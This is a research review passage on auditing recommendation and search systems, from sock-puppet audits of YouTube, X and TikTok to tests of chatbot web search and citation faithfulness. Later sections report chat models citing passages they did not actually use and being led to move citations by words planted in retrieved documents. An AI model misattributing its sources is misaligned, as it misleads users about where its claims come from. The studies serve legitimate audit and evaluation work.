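Hidden influences on rankings are older than the web. American Airlines launched its flight reservation system, SABRE, in 1960 and later used it to sell other airlines' flights as well. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), travel agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, so American picked ranking criteria that favored its own flights. Agents and competitors noticed that the first flight was often longer and more expensive than the alternatives. American's president told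 Congress that the airline had built the system in order to give its own flights this preferential display. In 1984, US regulators required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed investigating online rankings without that kind of disclosure, using a method from research on discrimination in hiring and housing.

### From job applications to user accounts

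In a typical hiring study, researchers write résumés with equal education and experience, randomly give each one a name such as Emily or Lakisha, and send them to real employers. If the two names get very different reply rates across many employers, the name is the likely cause. The employers don't have to explain their decisions or know that they are biased. Studies that send actors to interviews are less reliable, because two actors differ in more than their race and may unintentionally provoke the treatment they expect.

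Neither a single rejection in a hiring study nor a single odd recommendation on YouTube proves much. Hiring studies estimate how common discrimination is across many employers, but an audit of a platform usually concerns one company, so researchers have to test the same system many times.

Sandvig and colleagues distinguish five types of audit:

- **Code audit:** Researchers read the ranking code. Companies rarely allow this, and the code may look harmless even when the results are not. In 2012, some YouTube uploaders marked their videos as responses to popular news videos and used pictures of their cleavage to attract clicks. The problem came from how people used the response feature, which nobody could have seen in the code alone.
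- **User survey:** Researchers ask people what they saw and did. The answers depend on memory, and people who see different things usually also behave differently.
- **Scraping audit:** A program sends many queries to a platform and saves the responses. It does not imitate a user, so it can miss personalization.
- **Sock puppet audit:** Researchers create simulated users, called sock puppets, and control everything they do.
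- **Crowdsourced audit:** Researchers recruit real people to run the tests, which gives them realistic accounts but less control.

### How much Google personalized its results

Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) combined sock puppets with crowdsourcing in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. The article extends a 2013 conference paper and reports experiments from fall 2012 and spring 2013.

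Two people can get different results for the same query without any personalization. Google constantly updates its web index, its data centers may hold different versions of the index, and it tests new rankings on some searches. An earlier search can also affect a later one. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing retailer, Google included results about the retailer's stores in Hawaii.

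One search can affect the results of the next, which the researchers called the carry-over effect. To measure how long it lasted, they had one browser search for "test", wait, and then search for "touring", while another searched only for "touring". When the wait was less than 10 minutes, the two browsers shared about seven of 10 results for "touring", because the first also got pages about Turing tests. After 10 minutes the effect disappeared.

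The main experiments used six controls:

1. Every search went through the ordinary web page, because programming interfaces sometimes return different results.
2. All accounts searched for the same thing at the same time.
3. All searches went to one fixed server address, to avoid differences between data centers.
4. Accounts waited 11 minutes between searches, to avoid carry-over.
5. Searches came from the same block of internet addresses, so that Google would place them in the same location.
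6. Each experiment included two identical accounts. Any difference between them was noise.

To study real users, the researchers paid 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts to run 80 searches through a server the researchers controlled. For every search, the researchers ran the same query at the same time from two new accounts with almost no history. They compared each participant's results with those of the new accounts, then compared the new accounts' results with each other. The first comparison found differences more often than the second, by 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing.

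Suppose identical accounts differ on 5% of results because of noise, and participants differ from new accounts on 17%. Personalization then accounts for the other 12 percentage points, so at least 12 of every 17 differences, or about 71%, would not have occurred without it. A single page of 10 results would have 1.7 differences on average, compared with 0.5 from noise alone, so one pair of screenshots is weak evidence of personalization.

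The real figure for Google was probably higher than 11.7 points. Participants had to use unencrypted searches, for which Google turned off some personalization.

The researchers then created accounts to find out which user characteristics affected search results. To test gender, for example, they used one male account, one female account, one marked "other" and a second female account to measure noise. The accounts ran 120 queries a day for 30 days. Only location and being logged in had a measurable effect, while age, gender, browser and search history had none. In one test, an account searched for news 24 times a day and clicked on Fox News whenever it appeared in the top 10 results, but Google did not rank the site higher. The researchers caution that longer experiments might find an effect of search history.

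Location was difficult to control. All the participants' searches went through the same server, yet Google still returned stores near some participants' homes, so it must have inferred their locations some other way. Separately, the researchers rented 22 machines from one Amazon data center in Virginia, and Google gave nine of them British results. If they had assigned those nine machines to one group of accounts, they could have mistaken the location error for personalization.

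*Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) extended this approach to hundreds of automated browsers and eight search engines. The browsers deleted their cookies and other stored data after each query and started a new set of searches together every seven minutes. Some used different machines and internet addresses under otherwise identical conditions, so the researchers could measure unexplained variation.

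### Why two YouTube audits reached different conclusions

A YouTube homepage depends on what a person has watched, which is partly the person's own choice. A homepage full of political videos therefore doesn't show whether YouTube or the viewer is responsible for them.

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets on political videos. Each puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five categories, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers recorded each puppet's homepage, then had the puppet follow the "up next" recommendation up to 20 times. They estimated each video's slant, from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), by checking which political figures its audience followed on Twitter.

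YouTube mostly recommended videos that matched the puppets' training. The top homepage video was very right for 65.5% of the very-right puppets and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. But following recommendations led to videos that were only slightly more extreme, with average slant moving from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left puppets and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right ones. With so many puppets, even shifts this small were statistically significant. The published version of the paper found no meaningful increase, but an earlier version, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), had reported somewhat larger shifts and described the recommendations as "increasingly radical".

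Channels listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic accounted for 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of puppets encountered at least one such channel. These figures are consistent, because a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives a 33% chance of at least one encounter.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) asked whether following recommendations leads people to more partisan videos than they would otherwise watch. They used the viewing histories of 125 people, 93 of whom watched a lot of far-right content. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each account. One account, the control bot, then watched the next 60 videos in the history.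 The other three, called "counterfactual bots", followed simple rules: one always took the first video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

The researchers then calculated a preference gap:

- preference gap = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the counterfactual bot's videos

The gap was positive for all three rules, meaning that following recommendations led to less partisan videos than the person had watched. It was small for centrists and largest for people who watched the most far-right videos. In the researchers' regression, each additional far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. Thirty more such videos would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, about one standard deviation of the partisanship scores.

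The two studies sound contradictory but mostly make different comparisons. Haroon and colleagues compared puppets with different viewing histories. Very-right puppets got a very-right video at the top of the homepage 65.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for centrist puppets, so YouTube clearly responded to what they had watched. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with a person's own viewing. By that standard, Haroon and colleagues' results also suggest moderation, because the very-right puppets had watched only very-right videos but did not always get one at the top of the homepage.

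The methods also differed. Haroon and colleagues used logged-out puppets with implausibly uniform histories and rated videos individually. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used logged-in accounts with real histories but gave every video from a channel the same score, which works poorly for a channel such as CNN, whose videos vary in slant.

Counterfactual bots do not completely separate a viewer's choices from the recommender's influence. A person's recorded history includes videos that YouTube recommended at the time, so the control bot does not show what they would have watched without recommendations. The experiment supports only the conclusion that, for far-right viewers, automatically following recommendations led to less partisan videos than their actual mix of choices and recommendations did.

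Audits also disagree about which political side YouTube favors. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a right-wing bias, while *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reached the opposite conclusion using 360 logged-in bots. YouTube's bias is hard to determine partly because the platform has more than one algorithm. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) count at least six features that recommend content, including the homepage, search and autoplay.

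These features also respond to viewing history at different speeds. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues switched bots from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. An 11-minute wait would not prevent this carry-over. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, avoided the problem by using each sock puppet only once.

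Researchers can also use sock puppets to test whether users can undo an influence. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had puppets watch 40 videos on one topic and then try to get rid of similar recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of these recommendations from the homepage on average. A control group only refreshed the page, so the researchers could check how much the recommendations would have changed anyway.

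These audits measure what YouTube recommends, not whether the videos change anyone's mind. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested this by having real viewers choose up to five videos from recommendations that were either balanced or mostly from one side. The slanted recommendations had little effect on viewers' political attitudes.

### AI agents as test users

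A puppet that watches every video for 30 seconds and always accepts the next recommendation does not behave much like a person. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide what each puppet did. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and surveys of political attitudes, and ran 80 accounts on X for each persona, 1,120 in total. GPT-4o read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts ran from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28.

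This design can separate the effects of a user's profile from those of the user's behavior. In an ordinary audit, a puppet with an older user's profile might also follow a script written for older users, so researchers cannot tell whether X responded to the profile or the script. Morosini and colleagues gave all 80 accounts for a persona the same instructions. They changed the age visible to X on 20 accounts, the gender on another 20 and the location on another 20, and left the last 20 unchanged.

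X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed. Ranking could explain the difference, but so could posts from accounts the user does not follow, which only the algorithmic feed includes. Changing a persona's age, gender or location had little effect on average. Within individual personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as chance would produce, so roughly half of the significant effects may be false positives. Further tests nevertheless indicated that X treated some personas differently.

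The agents are more flexible than scripted puppets but not necessarily realistic. Their instructions encouraged them to act on at least one in every five posts, and they behaved as GPT-4o predicted each persona would. Using the same instructions makes comparisons within a persona fair, but a real person of that description might not get the same feed.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) still used conventional puppets in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, running 323 week-long tests in three states. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favorable to their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. Engagement measures such as likes and views did not explain the gap. The researchers could not determine whether it came from TikTok's ranking rules, the supply of videos or something else.

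### Detection, terms of service and short-lived findings

Platforms try to block bots. Yandex, a Russian search engine, allowed so few requests from each internet address that Ulloa and colleagues collected only its first page of text and news results. The bots in the left-leaning YouTube audit had common American names and separate phone numbers. Morosini and colleagues added humanlike pauses and created accounts gradually, but X still temporarily locked some of them.

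Blocked accounts can bias the results if a platform blocks one group more than another. Morosini and colleagues checked for this and found no evidence of it. Ibrahim and colleagues created 21 TikTok accounts a week for 27 weeks, or 567 in total, and their 323 successful runs represent only 57% of them.

Fake accounts may also violate a platform's terms of service. Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic and cite the US case *Sandvig v. Barr* as allowing researchers to break such terms. This reads the case too broadly, because it concerned criminal liability under a computer fraud law. A platform can still suspend the accounts. Sandvig and colleagues also raise the ethical problem that audits usually deceive people or companies without their consent, which they argue only important questions justify.

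The findings can also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies and got significantly different results. TikTok changed so often that the researchers had to modify their code during their own short project. Old versions of a platform usually can't be recovered. After YouTube made major changes to its recommendations in 2019, Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not test whether earlier reports of radicalization had been accurate at the time.

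### Adapting the controls to chat models

Most of these controls also make sense for chatbots that search the web, but some need changes.

| Control in search and video audits | Equivalent for a chat model |
|---|---|
| Run all accounts at the same time | Do the same, since the model, its system prompt and the sources it finds may change from day to day |
| Use the ordinary web page | Use the consumer app if the audit is about what ordinary users see |
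| Wait 11 minutes or use a new account | Start a new conversation and turn off stored memory, or use a new account |
| Keep the location the same | Do the same, and check whether the chatbot has the user's location from another source |
| Run one duplicate account | Run many duplicates of every condition |
| Keep the search query the same | Keep the user's question the same and record the queries the model writes |
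| Compare lists of links | Choose in advance which claim or recommendation to compare |

Hannák and colleagues needed only one duplicate because Google's results were fairly stable. In one of their tests, two identical browsers got almost exactly the same set of results, although the order varied more. Chat models are less stable, since identical runs can reach opposite conclusions.

Subtracting the differences between identical pairs can then hide a real effect. Suppose a model recommends a product in 50% of runs for one user and 62% for another. Two runs for the first user disagree half the time. A run for the first user and a run for the second also disagree half the time, because 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.5. The subtraction gives zero, even though the second user gets the recommendation 12 percentage points more often.

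In general, if the two rates are p0 and p1:

- extra disagreement = (p1 − p0) × (1 − 2p0)

This is close to the true difference when p0 is close to zero, but it has the wrong sign when p0 is above 50%. Auditors of chat models should therefore compare the two rates directly. They would need roughly 270 runs per user for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 62% at the usual 5% significance level.

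Models that write their own queries help to choose what they retrieve, much as YouTube viewers help to choose what they see, and this creates a similar problem for auditors. When Grok searched for Musk's stance on the Israel-Palestine conflict, the results were one-sided because the query was. An auditor who looked only at the retrieved pages might wrongly blame the search engine.

An auditor with a chat log that includes the queries can test these steps separately. The auditor can change a detail about the user and count how often the model's queries change. They can then submit one of those queries from both accounts at the same time to see whether the search engine returns different results. A neutral query such as "Israel Palestine conflict" would provide a further comparison, much as the counterfactual bots did on YouTube. To test whether the model also reads the same pages differently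 for different users, the auditor needs a counterfactual replay in which only the detail about the user changes.

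## Donated chatbot conversations with their search logs

Many chatbot users can get a log like this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which for a chatbot includes their conversations and often the searches behind the answers. Amani and colleagues recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. These users requested their files and donated them, for a total of 171,264 conversations.

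The donors are not a random sample. ChatGPT conversations make up 84% of the total, and 300 of the 310 people who donated them came from an earlier study, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). That study accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

DeepSeek's files also contain no search queries, and the study's averages imply that ChatGPT's contain them for only about 15,700 of the 42,273 answers that involved a search, or 37%. Outsiders cannot check the conversations because the researchers promised not to publish them and to delete them within three years.

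People use different chatbots for different things, so the researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company through its API. The prompts were opening messages from the donated ChatGPT conversations. They were chosen so that half had originally led to a search, so the search rates in this experiment do not reflect everyday use.

### When the models searched

GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of the 1,000 prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

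Differences in the companies' search instructions could explain some of this. Among OpenAI's models, swapping instructions changed the counts less than swapping models did. But the researchers did not swap instructions between companies, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between GPT-5.3-chat and Claude comes from instructions.

The researchers also turned search off for the prompts on which each model had chosen to search. Another language model rated the accuracy of both sets of answers from 1 to 5. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's average from 2.81 to 3.50 but lowered Claude's from 3.41 to 3.29. This comparison measures the influence of search as a whole, not of any one page. The ratings are also unreliable. When three people rated 30 answers, they were usually within a point of each other, but by a stricter measure their agreement was about what chance would produce.

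### Which sites the searches returned

In the donated conversations, answers that used search varied a lot in how many pages the chatbot retrieved and what share of them it cited.

| Platform | Pages retrieved per answer | Pages cited per answer | Share of retrieved pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% |

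When accessed through its API, Grok-4.3 cited 25.5% of the pages it retrieved. The prompts and model versions also differed, but an auditor who tested only the API could get a very misleading picture of what Grok's users see.

Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok and ranked highly for DeepSeek, but they were missing from Claude's leading sites, which included GitHub, Stack Overflow and Microsoft's technical documentation. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, was prominent only in DeepSeek's results. Some of these differences may reflect who donated, since Claude's users may ask more programming questions, but the leading sites also differed when every model received the same 1,000 prompts.

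Amani and colleagues attribute these preferences to the platforms' search engines. But the models wrote their own queries, which could also be responsible. Chen and Koudas provide a better test in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026). They put 651 questions about US home internet service to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, recorded its queries and the pages it retrieved, then ran the same queries on Google and Bing. Of the pages ChatGPT's search returned, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 results and 99% from Bing's top 30. About half were on websites that Google did list, but Google listed different pages from those sites. The search engine therefore makes a large difference even when the queries are the same.

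What a model learned in training also affects what it retrieves. Chen and Koudas asked the model, with search off, which brands it would recommend for each question. With search on, it included a brand in its queries 67% of the time if it had recommended that brand from memory, and 11% of the time otherwise. A brand's own page may therefore appear in a log because the model named the brand in its query.

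### Claims that match pages the answer did not cite

Amani and colleagues next tried to find a source for each statement in the answers. A language model split every answer into short claims that make sense on their own. For example, a sentence saying that a museum opened in 1990 and is free on Sundays would become two claims. The researchers downloaded the text of the pages, and a language model judged whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

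The researchers looked for support for each claim first in the citation immediately after it, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in pages that the search had returned but the answer had not cited. The citation immediately after the claim supported 30% to 46% of claims. Uncited pages were the only support for 14% to 53%, depending on the platform and on whether the answers were donated or rerun. At least 15% to 20% matched nothing the search had returned, and the researchers suggest that these claims may come from the model's parametric knowledge.

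The middle figure is more striking because of the order of the checks. A claim is placed in the uncited group only if no cited page supports it, so the group excludes claims for which the answer cited one of several equally good sources.

But a match shows only that the model could have taken the claim from the page. A typical ChatGPT answer had about 24 uncited pages to compare with, and having more pages makes it more likely that one contains something the model would have written anyway. For example, Claude Shannon's birth date would match any biography of him in the results. A page can also influence an answer without supporting any claim in it, for instance by suggesting which products to compare. Because the researchers downloaded the pages themselves, a claim could also look unsupported if the page had changed or blocked their software.

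The study has most of what it needs to estimate how many matches are coincidences. The researchers already had answers to the same prompts with search turned off, and they could check the claims in those answers against the pages retrieved when search was on. The model wrote the search-off answers without seeing those pages during the run. If 30% of their claims matched anyway, a similar rate in the answers written with search on would be no evidence that the model had used the pages.

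The judge's accuracy is another concern. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93% of 30 sampled examples, but the annotators agreed with each other only 78% of the time. The sample also tested only support from cited pages, not from the uncited pages behind the study's most striking result. To avoid sending private conversations to a competitor, the researchers used a different judge for each platform, made by the chatbot's own company, so the judges may account for some of the differences between platforms.

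Chen and Koudas found a similar gap for brand names. Of the brands that ChatGPT mentioned but the user had not, 46% did not appear on any page the answer cited. Some may have come from uncited pages, but a separate experiment shows that the model's memory also affects which brands it recommends. The researchers gave the model fixed product descriptions, attached brand names at random and stated in the prompt that the names carried no information. The same description reached the model's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

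### Audits that see only the citations

Many audits of AI search examine only the citations in finished answers. This is sensible for studying what users can see and click on, but it leaves out the pages that the model retrieved and did not cite. In the donated conversations, these were the large majority of retrieved pages on every platform.

For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity. Software that detects AI-written text flagged about 16% of the cited pages they could download, from 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Copilot. These figures don't show whether Copilot cites AI-written pages at a higher rate than other pages, because that depends on what share of the pages it retrieved were AI-written. The rates would be the same if that share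 was also 28%, but Copilot would be citing AI-written pages at a higher rate if it was only 10%.

A missing citation is also ambiguous. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and found that 82% of Grok's answers cited no website. They suggest that Grok may rely more on internal knowledge or have stricter rules for displaying sources. In the donated conversations, Grok's searches returned about 41 pages per answer and it cited fewer than one, so strict display rules could hide many sources. From the citations alone, an auditor cannot distinguish an answer written without a search from one written after retrieving 41 pages.

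Counting citations can also make a whole website look unimportant. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT often retrieved Reddit threads but rarely cited them, even when they ranked as highly in its search results as other pages. A search-marketing blog post, *ChatGPT Rebuilt Its Search Tool. I Read the New Language It Speaks*, describes one conversation in which 84 of the 221 retrieved entries were Reddit threads, none of which ChatGPT cited. The blogger suspects that the threads shaped ChatGPT's opinions of the products, but acknowledges that the log cannot prove it.

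*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) tries to look beyond citation counts by separating how often an engine selects a page from how much the page appears to influence the answer's text and structure.

A search log may not list every page the model retrieved. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, analyzed about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. The typical GPT-4o log listed two pages and the typical answer cited two, but 7% of GPT-4o's citations were missing from its logs. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the logs to little more than the cited pages, which would make attribution look nearly perfect.

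The donated conversations contain almost the same discrepancy, with about 7% of GPT-4o's citations missing from the recorded search results. Amani and colleagues treat such citations as parametric knowledge, meaning the model remembered the address. Neither study can rule out the other's explanation. The problem seems to have largely disappeared in newer models. For GPT-5.2, the donated logs included 99.9% of the cited pages, and Chen and Koudas found that all 22,315 addresses GPT-5.4 nano cited were in its search results.

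### The same question 50 times

A donated conversation usually contains one answer to each question, and another run might have produced different sources and a different answer. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) measured this variation by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions, each 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, for a total of 60,000 responses. The questions asked for lists, such as robot vacuum cleaners for apartments with pets. A set of 50 runs typically took less than 10 minutes, so changes in the news are unlikely to explain the variation.

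Two answers to the same question on the same engine named a different first item 32% of the time. On average, two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared 54% of their combined source websites, compared with 38% for Gemini and 85% for Perplexity. The Perplexity figure counts every source it displayed, while the other two count only citations. Individual pages are less stable than websites. In Chen and Koudas's tests, two ChatGPT runs on the same day shared only 15% of their cited pages and 2.7% of their search queries.

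Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found only a weak connection between changes in sources and changes in answers. They scored the similarity of two lists from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the top items. Among answers to the same question, those that shared a search query scored only 0.06 higher than those that did not on ChatGPT, and 0.12 higher on Perplexity. Even ChatGPT answers with the same query and the same cited websites averaged 0.82, where identical lists would score 1. Uncited pages and randomness in how the model writes could each account for some of the remaining variation, but the recorded sources are too incomplete to separate the two.

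If two donors ask for the best robot vacuum cleaner and their logs contain different pages and recommendations, an auditor would need to repeat both runs to measure how much the recommendations vary by chance before attributing the difference to the pages.

### Which engines disclose their queries

In *Ask Again*, the web versions of the engines returned search queries for about 97% of ChatGPT answers, 67% of Perplexity answers, and none of Gemini's. According to Chen and Koudas, Gemini's API does return the queries and the sources used, but not the full ranked list of results that OpenAI's API provides.

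Access to queries through a website can disappear without notice. Some companies sold tools that read ChatGPT's queries from an undocumented field in the data it sent to the browser. Search Engine Journal's *The Shortcut Behind Some AI Optimization Tools* reports that the field vanished when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, and that nobody outside the company knew whether this was deliberate. In August, the search-marketing blogger could still find queries elsewhere in the browser data, but within four days their format changed and the blogger's tool could no longer read them.

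## Changing one retrieved document and regenerating the answer

When an auditor edits a retrieved document in a counterfactual replay, what they learn depends on the edit and on what they measure afterwards, because either the answer or its citation can change without the other.

### Planting words to see whether the citation moves

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers using documents from a search. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The cited document must be among those the model retrieved, support the statement, and have had a causal effect on it. A post-rationalised citation can meet the first two conditions but fails the third.

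Two tests follow from this definition. Changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change either the answer or the evidence the model uses for it. Adding irrelevant material elsewhere should not change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same.

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, appended it to a different document and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was chosen at random, 57% if the model had originally judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had originally cited it for something else.

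Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it five passages per question and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there, unchanged.

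In each sentence, the researchers chose the four consecutive words with the most letters. After the rerun, a program found the sentence most similar to the original and checked whether that sentence cited the altered passage. The table shows how often the planted words moved the citation, in percentage points.

| Question set | Words added to a retrieved but uncited passage | Words added to a passage from another question |
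|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The first three sets use Wikipedia passages, and the last, RAGTruth, uses other web text. Khan and Bhuyan don't know whether the kind of text or the longer answers explain RAGTruth's lower rate.

### The control without planted words

These figures exclude citations that the model would have made without the planted words. There are essentially none for a retrieved but uncited passage. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always chose the likeliest next token, so it would repeat its original answer. For passages from other questions, the researchers had to run the control, and the model rarely cited those passages without the planted words.

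The control made a large difference in a third version of the test, in which the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. When they counted a citation to that passage anywhere in the answer, the rate without planted words was 100%, because they had selected passages that were already cited. The rate with planted words was 79% to 90%, which would look like very common post-rationalisation without the control. When they counted only citations for the sentence that supplied the words, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

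Wallat and colleagues' 55% figure also comes from documents the model had already cited, so it may include citations that the planted phrase did not cause. Their 57% figure does not have this problem, but it is still about four times Khan and Bhuyan's highest rate. One possible reason is that Command R+ could cite several documents for the same phrase, so it could cite an altered document alongside the one it had originally cited. In Khan and Bhuyan's test, the altered document had to replace the original citation. The models also differed, and Khan and Bhuyan included reruns in which the planted words did not reappear.

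Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, but their experiment measures how many citations move when the researchers offer the model a decoy. A model that answers from memory might choose the same well-matched passage both times, and its post-rationalised citation would pass the test. A citation that moves also does not show that the answer came from memory, because Qwen may have read Ledger's name in passage 1 and then cited passage 4.

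### Does the altered passage now support the claim?

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cites the altered passage might instead just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contains some of the claim's words. The Ledger example is vulnerable to this objection, because "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to supporting the claim when it follows a summary of a cartoon about the Joker.

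Partial support may explain some of the moves, but probably not all of them. If it explained them all, the words should have had much less effect in a passage on an unrelated subject, but the table shows that roughly half to three-quarters of the effect remained. The comparison isn't conclusive, because even an unrelated passage contains four words of the claim after the edit.

A better test would compare planting words that include the answer with planting words from the same sentence that do not. Researchers could also read the cases where the citation moved and judge how well the altered passage supports the claim, which Khan and Bhuyan have not done. They always put the planted words at the end of the passage, so position may matter too. Even on the charitable reading, the model cited a passage containing a fragment of the claim instead of one that fully supported it, so the citation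 is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a mechanism that could produce such behavior. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured how this changed its tendency to cite. Matching "Uganda" in the question to "Uganda" in the document had a large effect. The model's internal state at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive parts.

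When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved in citing by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of its missing citations, and the accuracy of its answers barely changed. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. But they did not trace how the model produced the answer, and they identified the mechanism in one small model with one document at a time.

### Training on correct answers

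Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find correct answers improves its citations. They used three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, and the reward depended mainly on the final answer.

Training did not noticeably help. The rates for Search-R1 and ReSearch were within 4.3 points of the original model's on every question set, and no difference was statistically significant. R-Search's citations moved more often than the original model's on all four sets, but only the 3-point increase on RAGTruth was significant. This may be because the reward did not depend on whether the agent cited the passage it had used.

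The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points, so it could easily have missed an improvement from 14% to 10%. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had run their own searches during training. All four models have about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

### Changing the fact in every passage

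Researchers can test whether an answer came from the retrieved documents by changing a fact in them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

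Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 when the altered passages gave that as the first iPhone's release year. When the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model gave the correct year, 1037, but still cited two of the altered passages.

In six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as to claims that followed the passages, so a citation barely helped a reader tell the two apart.

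Small details of the edit affected these rates a lot. At first, the researchers changed the passages' text but not their titles. A passage about the "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text and 2016 in its title, so a model that read the title appeared to be answering from memory. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The rate also depended on the size of the change. For the same model, it was 4.6% when a date was moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may be reading its sources carefully. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false number but also gave the original one and objected that the source seemed wrong. Larger models may do this more often, which would make the test harder to interpret.

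Replacing a fact in a document can still reveal that a model uses the document when removing it would not. Qwen2.5-7B could supply the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, so deleting the passages would probably have left many of those answers unchanged. Yet it gave the false number from the altered passages in 191 of those cases. Similarly, if changing Claude Shannon's birth date on the Wikipedia page changed the model's answer to match, that would show that the page can override the model's memory. It would be good but not conclusive evidence that the model took the date from the page in the original run, when the page and its memory agreed.

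Abbas and colleagues also ran software that checks whether a passage supports a claim, and it did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. They attribute this to models citing passages that agree with what they have written. None of the altered passages in this experiment contained the original number, so the software also missed plain contradictions. Their explanation would be good in ordinary use, but it does not account for those misses.

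### Moving and rewriting a cited page

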